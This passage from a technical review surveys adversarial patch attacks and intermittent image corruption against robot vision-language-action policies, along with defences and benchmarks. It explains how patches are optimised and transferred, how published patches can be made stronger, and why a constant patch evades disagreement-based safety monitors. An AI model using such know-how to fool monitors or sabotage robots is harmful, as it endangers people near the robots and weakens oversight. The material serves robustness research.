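|cos(p_i, w_j) − cos(p′_i, w_j)|.

Neither aim involves the correct action, so the same procedure works on policies with different action formats, which is why Xu and colleagues call it model-agnostic. They still optimise a separate patch for each policy using that policy's own encoder, so it isn't a black-box attack.

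OpenVLA's attention indicates how much weight the network gives to each part of the image. With a clean image, the instruction's words directed attention to the arm and the relevant objects. A random patch barely changed this in the first layer, but an EDPA patch drew most of the attention to itself.

The success rates below are averages over the four LIBERO suites, from three runs of 500 episodes per suite.

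| Policy | Clean | Random patch | EDPA patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 74.7% | 53.3% | 0% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.2% | 85.7% | 35.2% |
| π0 | 85.4% | 80.6% | 53.9% |

OpenVLA-OFT and π0 also use a wrist camera. Xu and colleagues put a separate patch in each view, so, unlike in LIBERO-Plus, the better results of these policies don't come from an unaltered second image. Xu and colleagues suggest that π0 benefits from having seen wrist images from the start of its training, while OpenVLA-OFT inherited an encoder trained mainly on scene images. This remains a guess, because the policies differ in many other ways. The test is also simpler than a real attack, in which both cameras would view the same sticker from different angles and the wrist camera would often not see it at all.

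### A defence, and why weak attacks flatter it

Xu and colleagues also propose a defence that retrains only the image encoder. Let E₀ be the original encoder, E the retrained one, v a clean image and v′ the same image with a patch. The training minimises

½‖E(v) − E₀(v)‖² + ½‖E(v′) − E₀(v)‖².

The term with v keeps the encoder's output on clean images close to the original, so the rest of the policy can stay as it is. The term with v′ trains the encoder to produce the same output when a patch is present. RobustVLA's training is similar but matches the predicted actions instead of the encoder's vectors. The patch keeps changing throughout training, which makes the encoder less likely to learn to ignore only one pattern.

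| Patch | Original OpenVLA | Retrained encoder |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.7% | 73.3% |
| Random | 53.3% | 72.9% |
| UPA | 2.6% | 38.6% |
| EDPA | 0% | 34.2% |
| UADA | 2.6% | 21.7% |

The retrained encoder lowers success on clean images by about one and a half points. With random patches, success stays within half a point of the rate without a patch. Under UADA, however, the robot still fails in nearly four out of five episodes, which a test with random patches alone would not have shown. Success under UADA also differs widely between suites, at 34.6% on LIBERO-Spatial and 2.6% on LIBERO-Long.

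Earlier experiments show the same problem. In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, a simulated walking robot earned a reward of about 4,620 without perturbation, 4,480 under random perturbation and 4,589 under an established attack. A stronger attack with the same bound on perturbation size reduced the reward to 914. Chen and colleagues found that a block-lifting policy succeeded 100% of the time under one untargeted attack, but only 2% of the time under the targeted version of DP-Attacker with the same bound.

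When an attack fails, the policy may be robust or the attack may be weak. A stronger attack could reduce the policy's success rate below the lowest measured so far. Researchers should therefore test a defence against several attacks, including new patches optimised against the defended policy. *CertVLA* (2026) proposes a certified defence, which aims to prove a limit on the effect of every attack within a stated bound, including attacks nobody has tried.

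### One patch for several policies

An attacker may not know which policy a robot runs. In *When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025, presented at CVPR 2026), Lu, Yu and colleagues optimised patches with full access to OpenVLA, then tested them on OpenVLA-OFT. Their method, UPA-RFAS, shifts OpenVLA's image features, draws the model's attention to the patch and weakens the match between image and instruction. A patch made from simulated images reduced the success rate of an OpenVLA-OFT version trained on all four suites from 98.3% to 5.8%. Patches made with the objectives that Wang and colleagues had tested left the success rate between 41% and 69%. When Lu and colleagues made the patch from real recordings, OpenVLA-OFT's success rate was 40.3%.

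They also attacked four versions of OpenVLA-OFT, each trained on one suite. The patch made from simulated images reduced average success from 97.0% to 43.5%. Success fell from 94% to 3% for the victim trained on LIBERO-Long, the suite the surrogate had learned, and four of the six older attacks were about as effective against that victim. The other three victims still succeeded in 43% to 66% of episodes under the new attack. A patch apparently transfers best when the surrogate and the victim have learned the same tasks.

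OpenVLA-OFT is also closely related to OpenVLA, which probably makes transfer easier. Lu and colleagues found that a linear formula could predict about 65% of the variation in a victim's image features from the surrogate's. They expect transfer to π0, which has a different design and training history, to be much harder.

In *Exploiting Vulnerabilities*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran π0 and RDT-1B repeatedly in simulation and adjusted the texture of a ball, three centimetres in radius, according to what the robots did. The search used no surrogate or gradients and took about a week on one data-centre GPU. They then placed the ball at random positions in the workspace on 13 tasks for a two-armed robot. The table gives the average success rates over these tasks.

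| Policy | Setting | Without ball | With ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | Clean table | 77% | 37% |
| RDT-1B | Clean table | 60% | 27% |
| π0 | Varied lighting, materials and clutter | 36% | 2% |
| RDT-1B | Varied lighting, materials and clutter | 33% | 2% |

Success fell by a similar amount in both settings, 31 to 40 percentage points, but in the harder one this eliminated nearly all successes. On a real robot performing five of the tasks, a printed version of the ball reduced success from 60.2% to 28.4% for π0 and from 43.2% to 17.6% for RDT-1B. This is stronger evidence of a physical threat than a digital patch can give. However, Yang and colleagues did not test a plain or randomly textured ball, so some of the loss may come from having any unfamiliar ball on the table.

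Two other papers from 2026 reduce what the attacker needs. *Black-Box Adversarial Patch Attacks on VLAs via Ancestor VLM Exploitation* (2026) attacks a policy through the vision-language model it was built on. In *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2026), the attacker designs the patch from only the first few frames of an episode.

### Why a random patch is a necessary control

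An optimised patch can harm a policy's performance through its pattern, but it may also hide something useful or disturb a policy that has never seen a sticker on the table. Testing with a random patch of the same size in the same place measures the harm that doesn't depend on optimisation.

Chen and colleagues made this comparison with patches covering about 5% of the image. They tested two versions of each diffusion policy, one built on a convolutional network and one on a transformer, and ran 50 episodes per condition.

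| Task and network | Clean | Random patch | Optimised patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move a can, convolutional | 98% | 90% | 16% |
| Move a can, transformer | 92% | 94% | 44% |
| Fit a square nut on a peg, transformer | 92% | 54% | 34% |
| Assemble a frame and hang a tool, transformer | 86% | 12% | 2% |
| Lift a block, convolutional | 100% | 100% | 100% |

On the tool task, the optimised patch reduced success by 84 points and the random patch reduced it by 74. Optimisation therefore accounts for only 10 points of the drop, and with 50 episodes that difference could be chance. On the can task with the convolutional network, nearly all the drop came from the optimised pattern. Distinguishing these cases requires the success rate with the random patch, as well as the clean and optimised rates.

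The effect of an adversarial patch has to be compared with that of a random patch from the same experiment. Two studies, by Wang and colleagues and by Xu and colleagues, put random patches of about the same size in front of OpenVLA, but success fell by about five points in one and 21 in the other. Placement may explain the difference. Wang and colleagues chose positions that left the robot and the objects visible, while Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their patches may sometimes cover important objects.

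*Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) shows that an attack can look more effective than it is when it isn't compared with an unoptimised patch. The paper's own black-box attack, which produces natural-looking patches, made OpenVLA fail in 86.0% of episodes, compared with 39.5% for an unoptimised patch and 23.5% for no patch. An older black-box method reached 42.3%, which is about 19 points above the rate with no patch but less than three points above the rate with an unoptimised one.

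Optimised patches don't always reduce success more than ordinary noise does. Yan and colleagues found that OpenVLA succeeded in about 24% of episodes with an optimised patch in the scene, but only 15% when unoptimised black and white specks covered the whole image. A patch on the robot's arm reduced success to zero. Their episodes ended after 200 steps, while the usual limit for LIBERO-Long is 520, so the robot may have run out of time in some of the failed episodes.

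### A patch that stays in view

In most of these tests, the patch is in the scene camera's image for the whole episode, so the time mask m(t) is always 1, as it was for the noise in LIBERO-Plus. The main exception is the wrist camera, because a real object may leave its view as the arm moves. Yang and colleagues report that a ball with a radius of five centimetres did less harm than one with a radius of three centimetres, and they attribute this to the larger ball moving partly out of view more often. But they changed the size and the visibility together, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of timing.

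The original OpenVLA returns one action per query, so a patch that stays in view for a 220-step episode has 220 chances to cause an error. A patterned shirt that passes the camera for two seconds would affect only 40 of those steps. A success rate of zero under a constant patch therefore doesn't show how many altered images the attack needs. In a demonstration in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, a real arm stopped when a printed patch appeared and resumed when it was removed, but Wu and colleagues found that a patch's effects can continue after it is gone.

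## Attacks that end and frames that drop out: two experiments on brief corruption

Two experiments from September 2026 examine image corruption that ends, or comes and goes, during a task. Wu and colleagues remove an adversarial patch partway through a task and measure how often the robot still finishes. Jiang corrupts a few camera images out of every seven and tests a lightweight way to limit the damage. Both build on earlier attacks against game-playing agents.

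### Attacking only at chosen moments

In the Atari game Pong, a wrong move is harmless while the ball is far away, but it can cost a point when the ball is about to reach the paddle. Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, used this to attack agents at selected moments only. The attacker in effect chooses the time mask m(t), which can take 2^L forms in an episode of L steps. That is far too many to search, so they used a simple rule. At each step, they calculated

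c = (probability of the agent's most likely action) − (probability of its least likely action),

and altered the image only when c reached a threshold. A large c usually means that the choice of action matters at that moment. The alteration was tiny, and its aim was to make the agent take its least likely action.

In one Pong game, altering the image at step 84 made the agent miss the ball, while altering it at step 25 had no effect on the score. Across five Atari games, attacking an average of 25% of the steps did as much damage as attacking all of them. Lin and colleagues did not test the same number of attacks at random steps, so the result doesn't show how much good timing reduced the number of attacks needed.

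Attacks on a fixed schedule provide a rough comparison. In *ARB4WM*, Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026) attacked agents that learn a model of their environment and carry a memory from one step to the next. The table gives the scores of R2-Dreamer, the most robust of their four agents, on four simulated control tasks. The maximum score is 1, and each score is averaged over several attack strengths, including zero. Scores in the middle column are also averaged over five kinds of optimised attack.

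| Frames altered | Optimised attacks | Random noise |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.52 | 0.91 |
| First half of the episode | 0.71 | 0.94 |
| Second half of the episode | 0.78 | 0.94 |
| Every second frame | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| Every fourth frame | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Every sixth frame | 0.95 | 0.96 |

Altering a quarter of the frames at regular intervals did little more harm than random noise, whereas Lin and colleagues did the full damage by attacking only a quarter of the steps. The agents and tasks differ, but the contrast suggests that the timing of an attack matters as well as the number of altered images.

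Attacks on the first half of the episode also did more harm than attacks on the second half. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the agents' memory, which can carry an early error forward, but the physical state can do the same. If an early attack makes a simulated figure fall over, the figure earns fewer points until it is upright again, while a late attack can't take away points already earned.

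### Restoring the simulator and removing the patch

Wu and colleagues measured the changes to the physical state that remain after an attack ends. They tested OpenVLA-OFT, which keeps no memory between queries, on LIBERO-Long and LIBERO-Goal. They attacked it with EDPA, a patch optimised to disrupt the image encoder, placed at a fixed position in both camera images. When the patch stayed in view, success fell from 91% to 9% on LIBERO-Long and from 94% to 20% on LIBERO-Goal. With a random patch, success was 80% and 95%, respectively.

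To find out what happens after the patch disappears, they took four steps:

1. Run the policy with the patch in view and save the state of the simulator between two action chunks.
2. Restore that state, remove the patch, and let the same policy continue with clean images.
3. Allow only as many further steps as the original episode had left.
4. Record whether the robot completes the task.

The recovery rate is the share of episodes in which it does.

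LIBERO's standard snapshot is not enough to restore an episode exactly, because it leaves out the gripper controller's internal command, the observation from the moment of saving, and some variables that set the position and appearance of fixtures. Without the gripper command, one of the numbers in the first action could change by 0.148. Without the fixture variables, some pixels differed by as much as 198 of 255 brightness levels. Either error could make an episode fail for reasons unrelated to the patch. Once Wu and colleagues saved these items too, a restored episode repeated the original actions exactly and ended at the same step with the same result.

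They measured the attack's length from its onset. To find the onset, they compared the policy's predictions with and without the patch at each chunk boundary. The onset was the first boundary where the patch shifted the predicted action further than 95% of random patches did, and did so again at the next boundary. They then removed the patch at onset, or one, two or five chunks later. Five chunks are 40 control steps, or two seconds.

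In LIBERO-Goal, the median onset came at step 10, the first boundary tested, but in LIBERO-Long it came at step 58. By then, small errors from the patch may already have moved the arm off course, which would explain why many LIBERO-Long episodes failed even when the patch disappeared at onset. The late onset also means that "two seconds" can understate how long the patch was visible.

### Three controls for the attack

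A low recovery rate after an attack doesn't prove that the optimised pattern was responsible. In *Uncovering Vulnerability of Vision-Language-Action Models under Joint-Level Physical Faults*, policies also recovered less often the longer a joint stayed locked, with no attacker involved. A patch could do lasting harm simply because it hides part of the scene, because it causes large errors, or because its errors keep pushing the arm the same way. Wu and colleagues used a separate control for each explanation:

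- **Random patch:** a patch of the same size in the same place, with random content.
- **Deviation-matched:** no patch, but an error in every chunk's actions that is as large as the error the adversarial patch caused at the same point. Its direction is random and changes with each chunk.
- **Fixed-direction:** errors of the same sizes, all in one random direction that stays the same for the whole episode.

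The adversarial excess is the recovery rate under a control minus the recovery rate after the attack, in percentage points. A positive excess means the attack left the robot in states that were harder to recover from.

### How often the robot recovered

The table gives recovery rates for episodes in which every version compared, including an unperturbed one, reached the relevant boundary.

| Suite and moment of removal | After attack | Fixed-direction | Deviation-matched | Random patch | Episodes |
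|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long, at onset | 77.9% | 92.2% | 97.4% | 94.8% | 77 |
| Long, 1 chunk later | 70.7% | 96.0% | 97.3% | 93.3% | 75 |
| Long, 2 chunks later | 64.9% | 94.6% | 93.2% | 94.6% | 74 |
| Long, 5 chunks later | 36.2% | 87.0% | 89.9% | 95.7% | 69 |
| Goal, at onset | 96.8% | 100% | 98.9% | 100% | 93 |
| Goal, 1 chunk later | 93.5% | 96.7% | 94.6% | 97.8% | 92 |
| Goal, 2 chunks later | 75.0% | 92.4% | 95.7% | 96.7% | 92 |
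| Goal, 5 chunks later | 39.3% | 85.4% | 93.3% | 93.3% | 89 |

The robot succeeded in every one of these episodes when the images were unperturbed, so a shortage of remaining steps can't by itself explain the failures. After five chunks on LIBERO-Long, the robot recovered from the attack in 25 of 69 episodes, compared with 60 under the fixed-direction control. The failure rate was therefore 50.7 percentage points higher under the attack, with a 95% confidence interval of 38 to 62. It was higher on all ten LIBERO-Long tasks and on nine of the ten LIBERO-Goal tasks, so the difference doesn't come from a few unusual tasks.

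The original OpenVLA recovered even less often. Five chunks after onset on LIBERO-Long, it recovered in 3.0% of 33 episodes after the attack, compared with 42.4% after a random patch. The random patch was the only control Wu and colleagues ran on this model. The two models are also closely related, so it is uncertain whether the effect extends to VLAs with a different design.

Every failed episode ran out of steps with all objects still in the workspace, so some might have succeeded with a longer limit. On LIBERO-Long, the attacked arm was in contact with the scene for 8.9 steps on average, compared with 3.9 for the random patch and 0.5 with no perturbation. Contact can't fully explain the excess, because the excess was nearly as large on LIBERO-Goal, where there was almost no contact.

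Wu and colleagues did not identify the cause. The patch's errors pointed in similar directions from one chunk to the next, but the fixed-direction control was even more consistent and did much less damage. Possibly, the policy can partly correct a constant push. If the arm drifts left, the next clean image shows the drift and the policy steers right. The error from a patch changes with the scene, so it could cancel that correction. The patch may also concentrate its error on the action numbers that matter most, such as the gripper command, while a random direction spreads it over all seven numbers.

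The controls may also have been slightly too weak. Wu and colleagues added the artificial errors before the simulator limited each action to its permitted range, so some errors may have been smaller than intended. This is unlikely to explain the whole 50-point gap.

### Delay in responding to an attack

If recovery becomes less likely with every chunk, a defence has to act quickly. To measure how quickly, Wu and colleagues trained a recovery adapter, a small set of extra weights for the policy. They trained it on states the robot had reached under attack, keeping only those from which the original policy succeeded without the patch but failed with it. On LIBERO-Long, 151 of 303 states met both conditions. The adapter learns to take the patched image and produce the actions the original policy would choose from a clean one.

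In this test, the patch stays in view to the end, and the adapter switches on either one chunk or five chunks after the patch appears. The patches did not appear in training. The table compares the adapter with ordinary adversarial fine-tuning, which adds patches to images from successful demonstrations, and with image augmentation, which changes properties such as brightness.

| Training | Long, 1 chunk | Long, 5 chunks | Goal, 1 chunk | Goal, 5 chunks |
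|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.7% | 7.7% | 21.4% | 21.4% |
| Image augmentation | 7.7% | 7.7% | 21.4% | 21.4% |
| Adversarial fine-tuning | 48.7% | 21.8% | 85.7% | 45.2% |
| Recovery adapter | 47.4% | 20.5% | 88.1% | 39.3% |

A delay of four more chunks, or 1.6 seconds, lowered the adapter's score by 27 points on LIBERO-Long and 49 on LIBERO-Goal. The adapter and adversarial fine-tuning gave similar results, and Wu and colleagues do not claim that the adapter is better. The samples are small, with 26 or 28 episodes for each of three training runs.

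These results are also an optimistic estimate of how well a complete defence would work. Wu and colleagues set the switching time themselves, whereas a real robot would first have to detect the attack. A one-chunk response leaves 0.4 seconds for detection. They also tested only states from which the original policy could still recover without the patch.

### Several predictions for one action

Some policies, unlike OpenVLA-OFT, combine each new chunk of actions with the unused actions from earlier chunks. Jiang tested whether this overlap can protect a robot from brief corruption.

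The main tests use diffusion policies. At each query, the policy takes the two latest observations and predicts 16 actions. The first is for a step that has already passed, so 15 are usable. In the standard setting, queries occur every two steps. Step 100 therefore has eight predicted actions, from the queries at steps 86, 88, 90 and so on up to 100. Step 101 has seven, because the predictions made at step 86 end at step 100.

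*Learning Fine-Grained Bimanual Manipulation with Low-Cost Hardware* (2023) introduced a way to combine such predictions, called temporal ensembling. The robot executes their weighted average, which makes its motion smoother. The original formula gives the oldest prediction the most weight, while Jiang's version favours the newest, with a weight of

w = exp(−0.01 × age),

where age is the number of queries since the newest prediction. Across eight predictions, the weights run only from 1 to 0.93, so the result is close to a plain average. In one of Jiang's tests under attack, the weighted and plain averages both gave 60% success, while using only the newest prediction gave 48%.

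*Temporal Action Selection for Action Chunking* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) replaces the average with a small network that picks one of the stored predictions, to make the robot react faster while keeping its motion consistent. The network needs extra training by reinforcement learning, and Jiang did not test it against corrupted images.

### Why the median resists a few bad predictions

Jiang proposes replacing the weighted average with the median and leaving everything else unchanged. Jiang takes the median (the middle value after sorting) separately for each number in the action. This needs no training and adds less than 0.3% to the computation for each decision.

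In an invented example, seven predictions for the hand's next sideways movement are 4.8, 4.9, 5.0, 5.1, 5.2, 5.3 and 5.4 millimetres. Corrupted images change some of them to −30, starting with the largest. For simplicity, the mean is unweighted.

| Bad predictions | Sorted values | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.8, 4.9, 5.0, **5.1**, 5.2, 5.3, 5.4 | 5.1 | 5.1 |
| 1 | −30, 4.8, 4.9, **5.0**, 5.1, 5.2, 5.3 | 0.0 | 5.0 |
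| 2 | −30, −30, 4.8, **4.9**, 5.0, 5.1, 5.2 | −5.0 | 4.9 |
| 3 | −30, −30, −30, **4.8**, 4.9, 5.0, 5.1 | −10.0 | 4.8 |
| 4 | −30, −30, −30, **−30**, 4.8, 4.9, 5.0 | −15.0 | −30 |

When the predictions are averaged, one bad prediction stops the hand and two reverse its direction. If the two bad values were −300 instead of −30, the mean would be −82, but the median would still be 4.9. With four bad predictions, the median is worse than the mean.

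The breakdown point of an estimate is the largest share of bad values it can tolerate before they can move it without limit. It is zero for the mean, because one sufficiently extreme value can move the mean any distance, and one half for the median. Suppose q of M predictions are bad and 2q < M. At most q values can lie below all the clean ones, and at most q can lie above them. The middle of the sorted list comes after the first q values counting from either end, so the median lies within the range of the clean predictions, however large the errors are.

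With an even number of predictions, the median is the average of the middle two. If exactly half the predictions are bad, one of those two can be bad, so the guarantee no longer holds.

Jiang calls this kind of damage sparse corruption because it affects only some of the predictions for a given action. The attack corrupts q consecutive queries out of every seven, changing pixel values by at most 0.03 on a 0-to-1 scale. Any seven consecutive predictions therefore include exactly q bad ones, while eight can include q + 1. The results below are for a simulated arm that moves a can into a bin. On clean images, it succeeded every time with either the mean or the median.

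| Corrupted queries out of 7 | Mean | Median | Bad predictions per action | Episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60.0% | 90.0% | 2 of 7, or 2–3 of 8 | 50 |
| 3 | 33.5% | 67.5% | 3 of 7, or 3–4 of 8 | 200 |
| 4 | 22.0% | 30.0% | 4 of 7, or 4–5 of 8 | 50 |

The median is guaranteed to be protected throughout when two queries are corrupted. With three, the guarantee fails for some actions because half their predictions are bad. With four, it fails everywhere, and the remaining eight-point gain could be chance.

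Jiang also checked the guarantee at individual steps. At 53,704 steps where some but fewer than half of the predictions were bad, the median never left the range of the clean predictions. The weighted mean left that range at 81–93% of such steps, depending on the test.

Across 25 combinations of task, network, query interval and corruption level, the median was never worse than the mean, and it was significantly better in 15 after correction for multiple comparisons. On clean images, switching to the median changed scores by −4 to +7 points, and no change was significant.

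The guarantee covers each action but not the whole task, because an attacker can still push the median towards one edge of the clean range step after step. When Jiang simulated the strongest such pushes on a task where the arm fits a nut on a peg, success fell to 65% with three of seven queries corrupted. The median can also help when the guarantee fails. With 15 predictions per action, eight of them bad, it raised success from 12% to 36%.

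Many current VLAs could not use this method without modification. OpenVLA returns one action per query, and Jiang notes that π0 discards the unused part of each chunk. π0's developers tried temporal ensembling and found that it reduced performance.

### Blank frames, frozen frames and real robots

Sparse corruption can occur without an attacker. For example, a camera driver might fill an image with zeros when a frame arrives late. On the can task, Jiang replaced the images at two of every seven queries with blank frames, and success fell from 100% to 51%. Taking the median raised it to 69%. With three blank queries in every seven, success was 12% with the mean and 18.5% with the median, and with four it was zero for both.

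The median recovered 37% of the loss from two blank queries, compared with at least 75% under the optimised attack, even though blank frames have no adversarial design. Jiang's explanation is that the policy often responds to a blank image with a wrong action that still lies within the range of the clean predictions, so the median, which removes outliers, does not remove it.

Jiang found that freezing the camera for the whole burst did much less harm than blanking it, lowering success by at most eight points. The burst covers two queries, or about four control steps, so the repeated frame is still nearly accurate. A single old frame, motion blur, and an object covering up to 48 of the image's 84 pixels in width also lowered success by at most eight points each. A short freeze is weak evidence about the effect of a long one. Suh and colleagues test feeds that stay black or frozen until the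 end of the episode.

The median can't compensate for a long outage either. When a camera fails for good, the newest predictions become bad first. In the standard setting, most predictions are still clean after three bad queries. The fourth comes six steps after the failure begins, and from then on at least half the predictions are bad, and soon all of them are.

Intermittent image loss also affects real robots. In *Targeted Modality Dropout for Real-Robot Manipulation Robust to Intermittent Vision Loss*, Shikada, Osamura and colleagues (2026) tested a two-armed robot on six tasks, such as folding a towel and pulling out a plug. The policy receives images from three cameras, a written instruction, and the robot's motor currents, which rise when the arm pushes against something. For each action chunk, the policy had a 10% chance of receiving no image information. This reduced successes from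 14 of 30 trials to 2 of 30. A difference that large would occur by chance about once in 1,000 times if the trials were independent. The robot's hands also made sudden jumps.

Their remedy changes the training. At each step, they estimate from the network's attention which input the policy relies on most, and hide that input in a share of the training examples that peaks at 60%. An added loss term encourages the policy to spread its attention over all the inputs. The new policy succeeded in 15 of 30 trials both with and without image loss.

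With all cameras working, the new policy did worse at closing a zipper, failing in all five trials while the ordinary policy succeeded in three. The test favours the new policy, since Shikada and colleagues removed image information as they had in training, by setting the encoded image vectors to zero. A real black frame would pass through the image encoder and produce nonzero vectors, so the policy might respond differently.

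### Corruption that shifts every prediction equally

If every prediction for an action contains the same error, there are no outliers to reject. Jiang calls this common-mode corruption. In the example, subtracting 10 from each of the seven clean predictions gives values from −5.2 to −4.6. Their median, −4.9, is 10 too low, but their spread is unchanged.

In general, let x₁ to x_M be the clean predictions and b the shared error. The mean, the median and similar estimates g all satisfy

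g(x₁ + b, …, x_M + b) = g(x₁, …, x_M) + b,

so the whole error passes through to the robot. Some safety monitors look for failures by measuring how much a policy's successive predictions disagree. Such a measure depends on differences between predictions, and b cancels out of every difference:

(x_i + b) − (x_j + b) = x_i − x_j.

A monitor of this kind would therefore miss the error however large b is.

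A patch that stays in view comes close to this case, because it looks much the same in every image. Under the patch that Chen and colleagues released for DP-Attacker, the policy succeeded at the can task 19% of the time with both the mean and the median. The two methods gave different outcomes in three of 200 episodes.

Jiang also rebuilt two published monitors, TIDE and ACC, and set their alarm thresholds on 500 clean episodes, as their designers prescribe. With a patch that reduced success to 4%, TIDE never raised an alarm and ACC raised one in 2% of episodes. Both monitors' scores were still usually higher in attacked episodes than in clean ones, so the patch apparently left some disagreement between predictions, but too little to reach the thresholds. Lower thresholds might catch more attacks but also cause more false alarms.

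Monitors can detect some lasting corruption. When Jiang attacked every query with a newly optimised change, the policy always failed the can task, but both monitors raised an alarm in 98% of episodes. The errors pointed in a similar direction from query to query but differed in size, so the predictions still disagreed. Detection by these monitors depends on whether the errors are equal, not on how long the corruption lasts.

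### Recalibrating the patch attack

Since the median can't help against a constant patch, Jiang also tested a defence, adapted from Xu and colleagues, that retrains the image encoder. Jiang first checked whether the DP-Attacker patch was as strong as it could be. An optimiser changes a patch in many small steps, and if the steps are too small, it stops well short of the most harmful pattern. Jiang changed the step size and kept the number of training passes the same. Each success rate comes from 200 episodes.

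| Patch | Can into bin | Nut on peg |
|---|---|---|
| Released by Chen and colleagues | 17.5% | 68.0% |
| Retrained with their stated settings | 18.5% | 70.0% |
| Retrained with steps 50 times as large | 2.5% | 47.5% |

Steps five times as large were enough to reduce success on the can task to 3%. The same method could therefore produce a much stronger patch than the published one, and any defence tested only against the published patch would seem more effective than it is.

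The retrained encoder raised success on the can task from 17.5% to 53.5% against the released patch, recovering 44% of the loss, but only from 2.5% to 9.5% against the strongest patch, recovering 7%. Retraining made the encoder much less sensitive, reducing its gradients to about a tenth of their former size. But the stronger attack uses only the sign of each gradient, so smaller gradients don't slow it down.

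Xu and colleagues keep changing the patch during training. When Jiang did this by optimising a new patch at every training step, the defence became worse, recovering 16% of the loss caused by the released patch and 4% of the loss caused by the strongest one. Jiang used different policies, so this doesn't overturn Xu's result for OpenVLA. The retrained encoder didn't help against brief attacks either. On the can task with two of seven queries corrupted, its effect ranged from recovering 13% of the loss to adding 11% to it, and none of the differences was significant.

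## Perturbations that begin mid-task: LIBERO-MAX and CALVIN-MAX

LIBERO-MAX (Zhang and colleagues, September 2026) tests how a policy copes when conditions change during a task by running every task twice, once with a sudden change and once without. Two months later, *CALVIN-MAX* (Pakdamansavoji, 2026) added a third run to separate the effect of the changed conditions themselves from the effect of the change happening mid-motion.

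### Two runs with the same beginning

Each of LIBERO-MAX's 8,000 cases specifies a task, a starting state, a random seed for the policy and one change. In the unchanged run, the policy attempts the task while the software records its actions. The changed run starts from the same state and replays those actions until the robot's hand first comes within 18 centimetres of a designated object. The change then takes place, and the policy continues the task. Without the replay, the policy might approach the object differently in the two runs, and a difference in the outcome could come from the approach instead of the change.

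Even the unchanged runs differ from standard LIBERO, because Zhang and colleagues took 5,600 cases from the LIBERO-Plus variants that Fei and colleagues generated and 2,400 from LIBERO-PRO, a similar benchmark. The lighting, camera position or layout may therefore already be unusual before any mid-task change is added. This is why OpenVLA-OFT succeeds in only 64.3% of the unchanged runs, compared with about 97% on standard LIBERO.

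Every pair has one of four outcomes. These are the counts for MolmoAct2, the VLA with the highest success rate after a change:

| | Succeeds with the change | Fails with the change |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds without it | 5,091 | 1,336 |
| Fails without it | 264 | 1,309 |

The paired difference is the average of the changed outcome minus the unchanged outcome, counting success as 1 and failure as 0:

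(264 − 1,336) / 8,000 = −13.4 percentage points.

Conditional regression is the share of otherwise successful episodes that the change turns into failures:

1,336 / (5,091 + 1,336) = 20.8%.

The 264 gains don't necessarily mean that the change made those tasks easier. Any disturbance alters the robot's later actions, and an attempt that would have narrowly failed may then succeed. Such gains can hide losses in the average success rate. After a sudden camera shift, the success rate of a WAM called HiMem-WAM barely changed, from 72.5% to 72.6%, even though it failed in 66 cases where it had succeeded before and succeeded in 67 where it had failed.

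### Results for 14 policies

Zhang and colleagues tested eight VLAs, five WAMs and VLA-JEPA, a VLA that also learns to predict future states. The last column covers only the 1,000 cases in which the change is sensor noise.

| Policy | Without change | With change | Difference | Successes lost | Difference, noise only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MolmoAct2 | 80.3% | 66.9% | −13.4 | 20.8% | −20.6 |
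| π0.5 | 79.7% | 65.7% | −13.9 | 21.6% | −22.3 |
| DM0.5 | 79.8% | 62.1% | −17.7 | 25.5% | −24.4 |
| Cosmos Policy (WAM) | 77.4% | 59.3% | −18.2 | 25.8% | −26.4 |
| HiMem-WAM | 73.0% | 57.7% | −15.3 | 26.6% | −27.5 |
| VLA-JEPA | 73.5% | 54.3% | −19.2 | 30.0% | −29.4 |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-0 | 70.3% | 52.0% | −18.3 | 30.3% | −19.8 |
| GR00T N1.7 | 69.3% | 50.0% | −19.3 | 33.7% | −17.3 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 64.3% | 43.2% | −21.1 | 37.1% | −28.3 |
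| DiT4DiT (WAM) | 65.1% | 39.4% | −25.7 | 42.3% | −67.9 |
| X-VLA | 62.6% | 37.7% | −24.9 | 43.3% | −30.0 |
| Light-WAM | 54.8% | 37.3% | −17.5 | 37.9% | −40.4 |
| Fast-WAM | 42.0% | 24.0% | −18.0 | 49.8% | −43.1 |
| SmolVLA | 26.1% | 15.0% | −11.0 | 56.1% | −18.5 |

Every policy did 11.0 to 25.7 points worse after a sudden change. The WAMs were neither consistently better nor worse than the VLAs. The policies also differ in size, training data and query interval, so the table can't show whether learning to predict the future helps.

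The size of the loss depends heavily on the type of change. Each type has 1,000 cases.

| Change | Median difference | Range over 14 policies |
|---|---|---|
| Target object moves | −41 | −52.5 to −23.9 |
| Camera shifts | −29 | −55.9 to +0.9 |
| Sensor noise begins | −27 | −67.9 to −17.3 |
| Destination moves | −25 | −52.4 to −13.8 |
| Five irrelevant objects appear | −13 | −26.3 to −3.5 |
| Obstacle appears | −4 | −8.3 to −1.8 |
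| Colours change | −3 | −24.4 to 0.0 |
| Lighting changes | −1 | −7.6 to +0.7 |

Of these changes, sensor noise is the clearest example of an image perturbation. Its time mask m(t) is 0 until the hand nears the object and 1 from then on.

The noise has two settings. The weaker one adds random pixel noise with a standard deviation of 24 on the 0–255 brightness scale and also covers up 8% of the image. The stronger one raises these values to 36 and 16%. Both standard deviations are much lower than the 70 that Guo and colleagues used in RobustVLA, though their Gaussian noise test didn't cover up any of the image.

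Fast-WAM's success rate fell from 43.4% to 0.3%. It had learned its robot actions from clean LIBERO demonstrations, but that can't fully explain the drop, because Cosmos Policy also learned from LIBERO demonstrations and lost only 26 percentage points.

In 3% to 12% of cases, depending on the policy, the hand never triggers the change, which slightly reduces the measured loss.

### Stale actions and more frequent queries

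Stale-action exposure, the number of old actions that the robot still executes after the change, depends mainly on the query interval. If the robot executes Q actions per query and the change is equally likely to fall at any point among them, between 0 and Q − 1 actions remain, or (Q − 1)/2 on average. The averages that Zhang and colleagues measured are close to this prediction:

| Policy | Actions per query | Predicted exposure | Measured exposure |
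|---|---|---|---|
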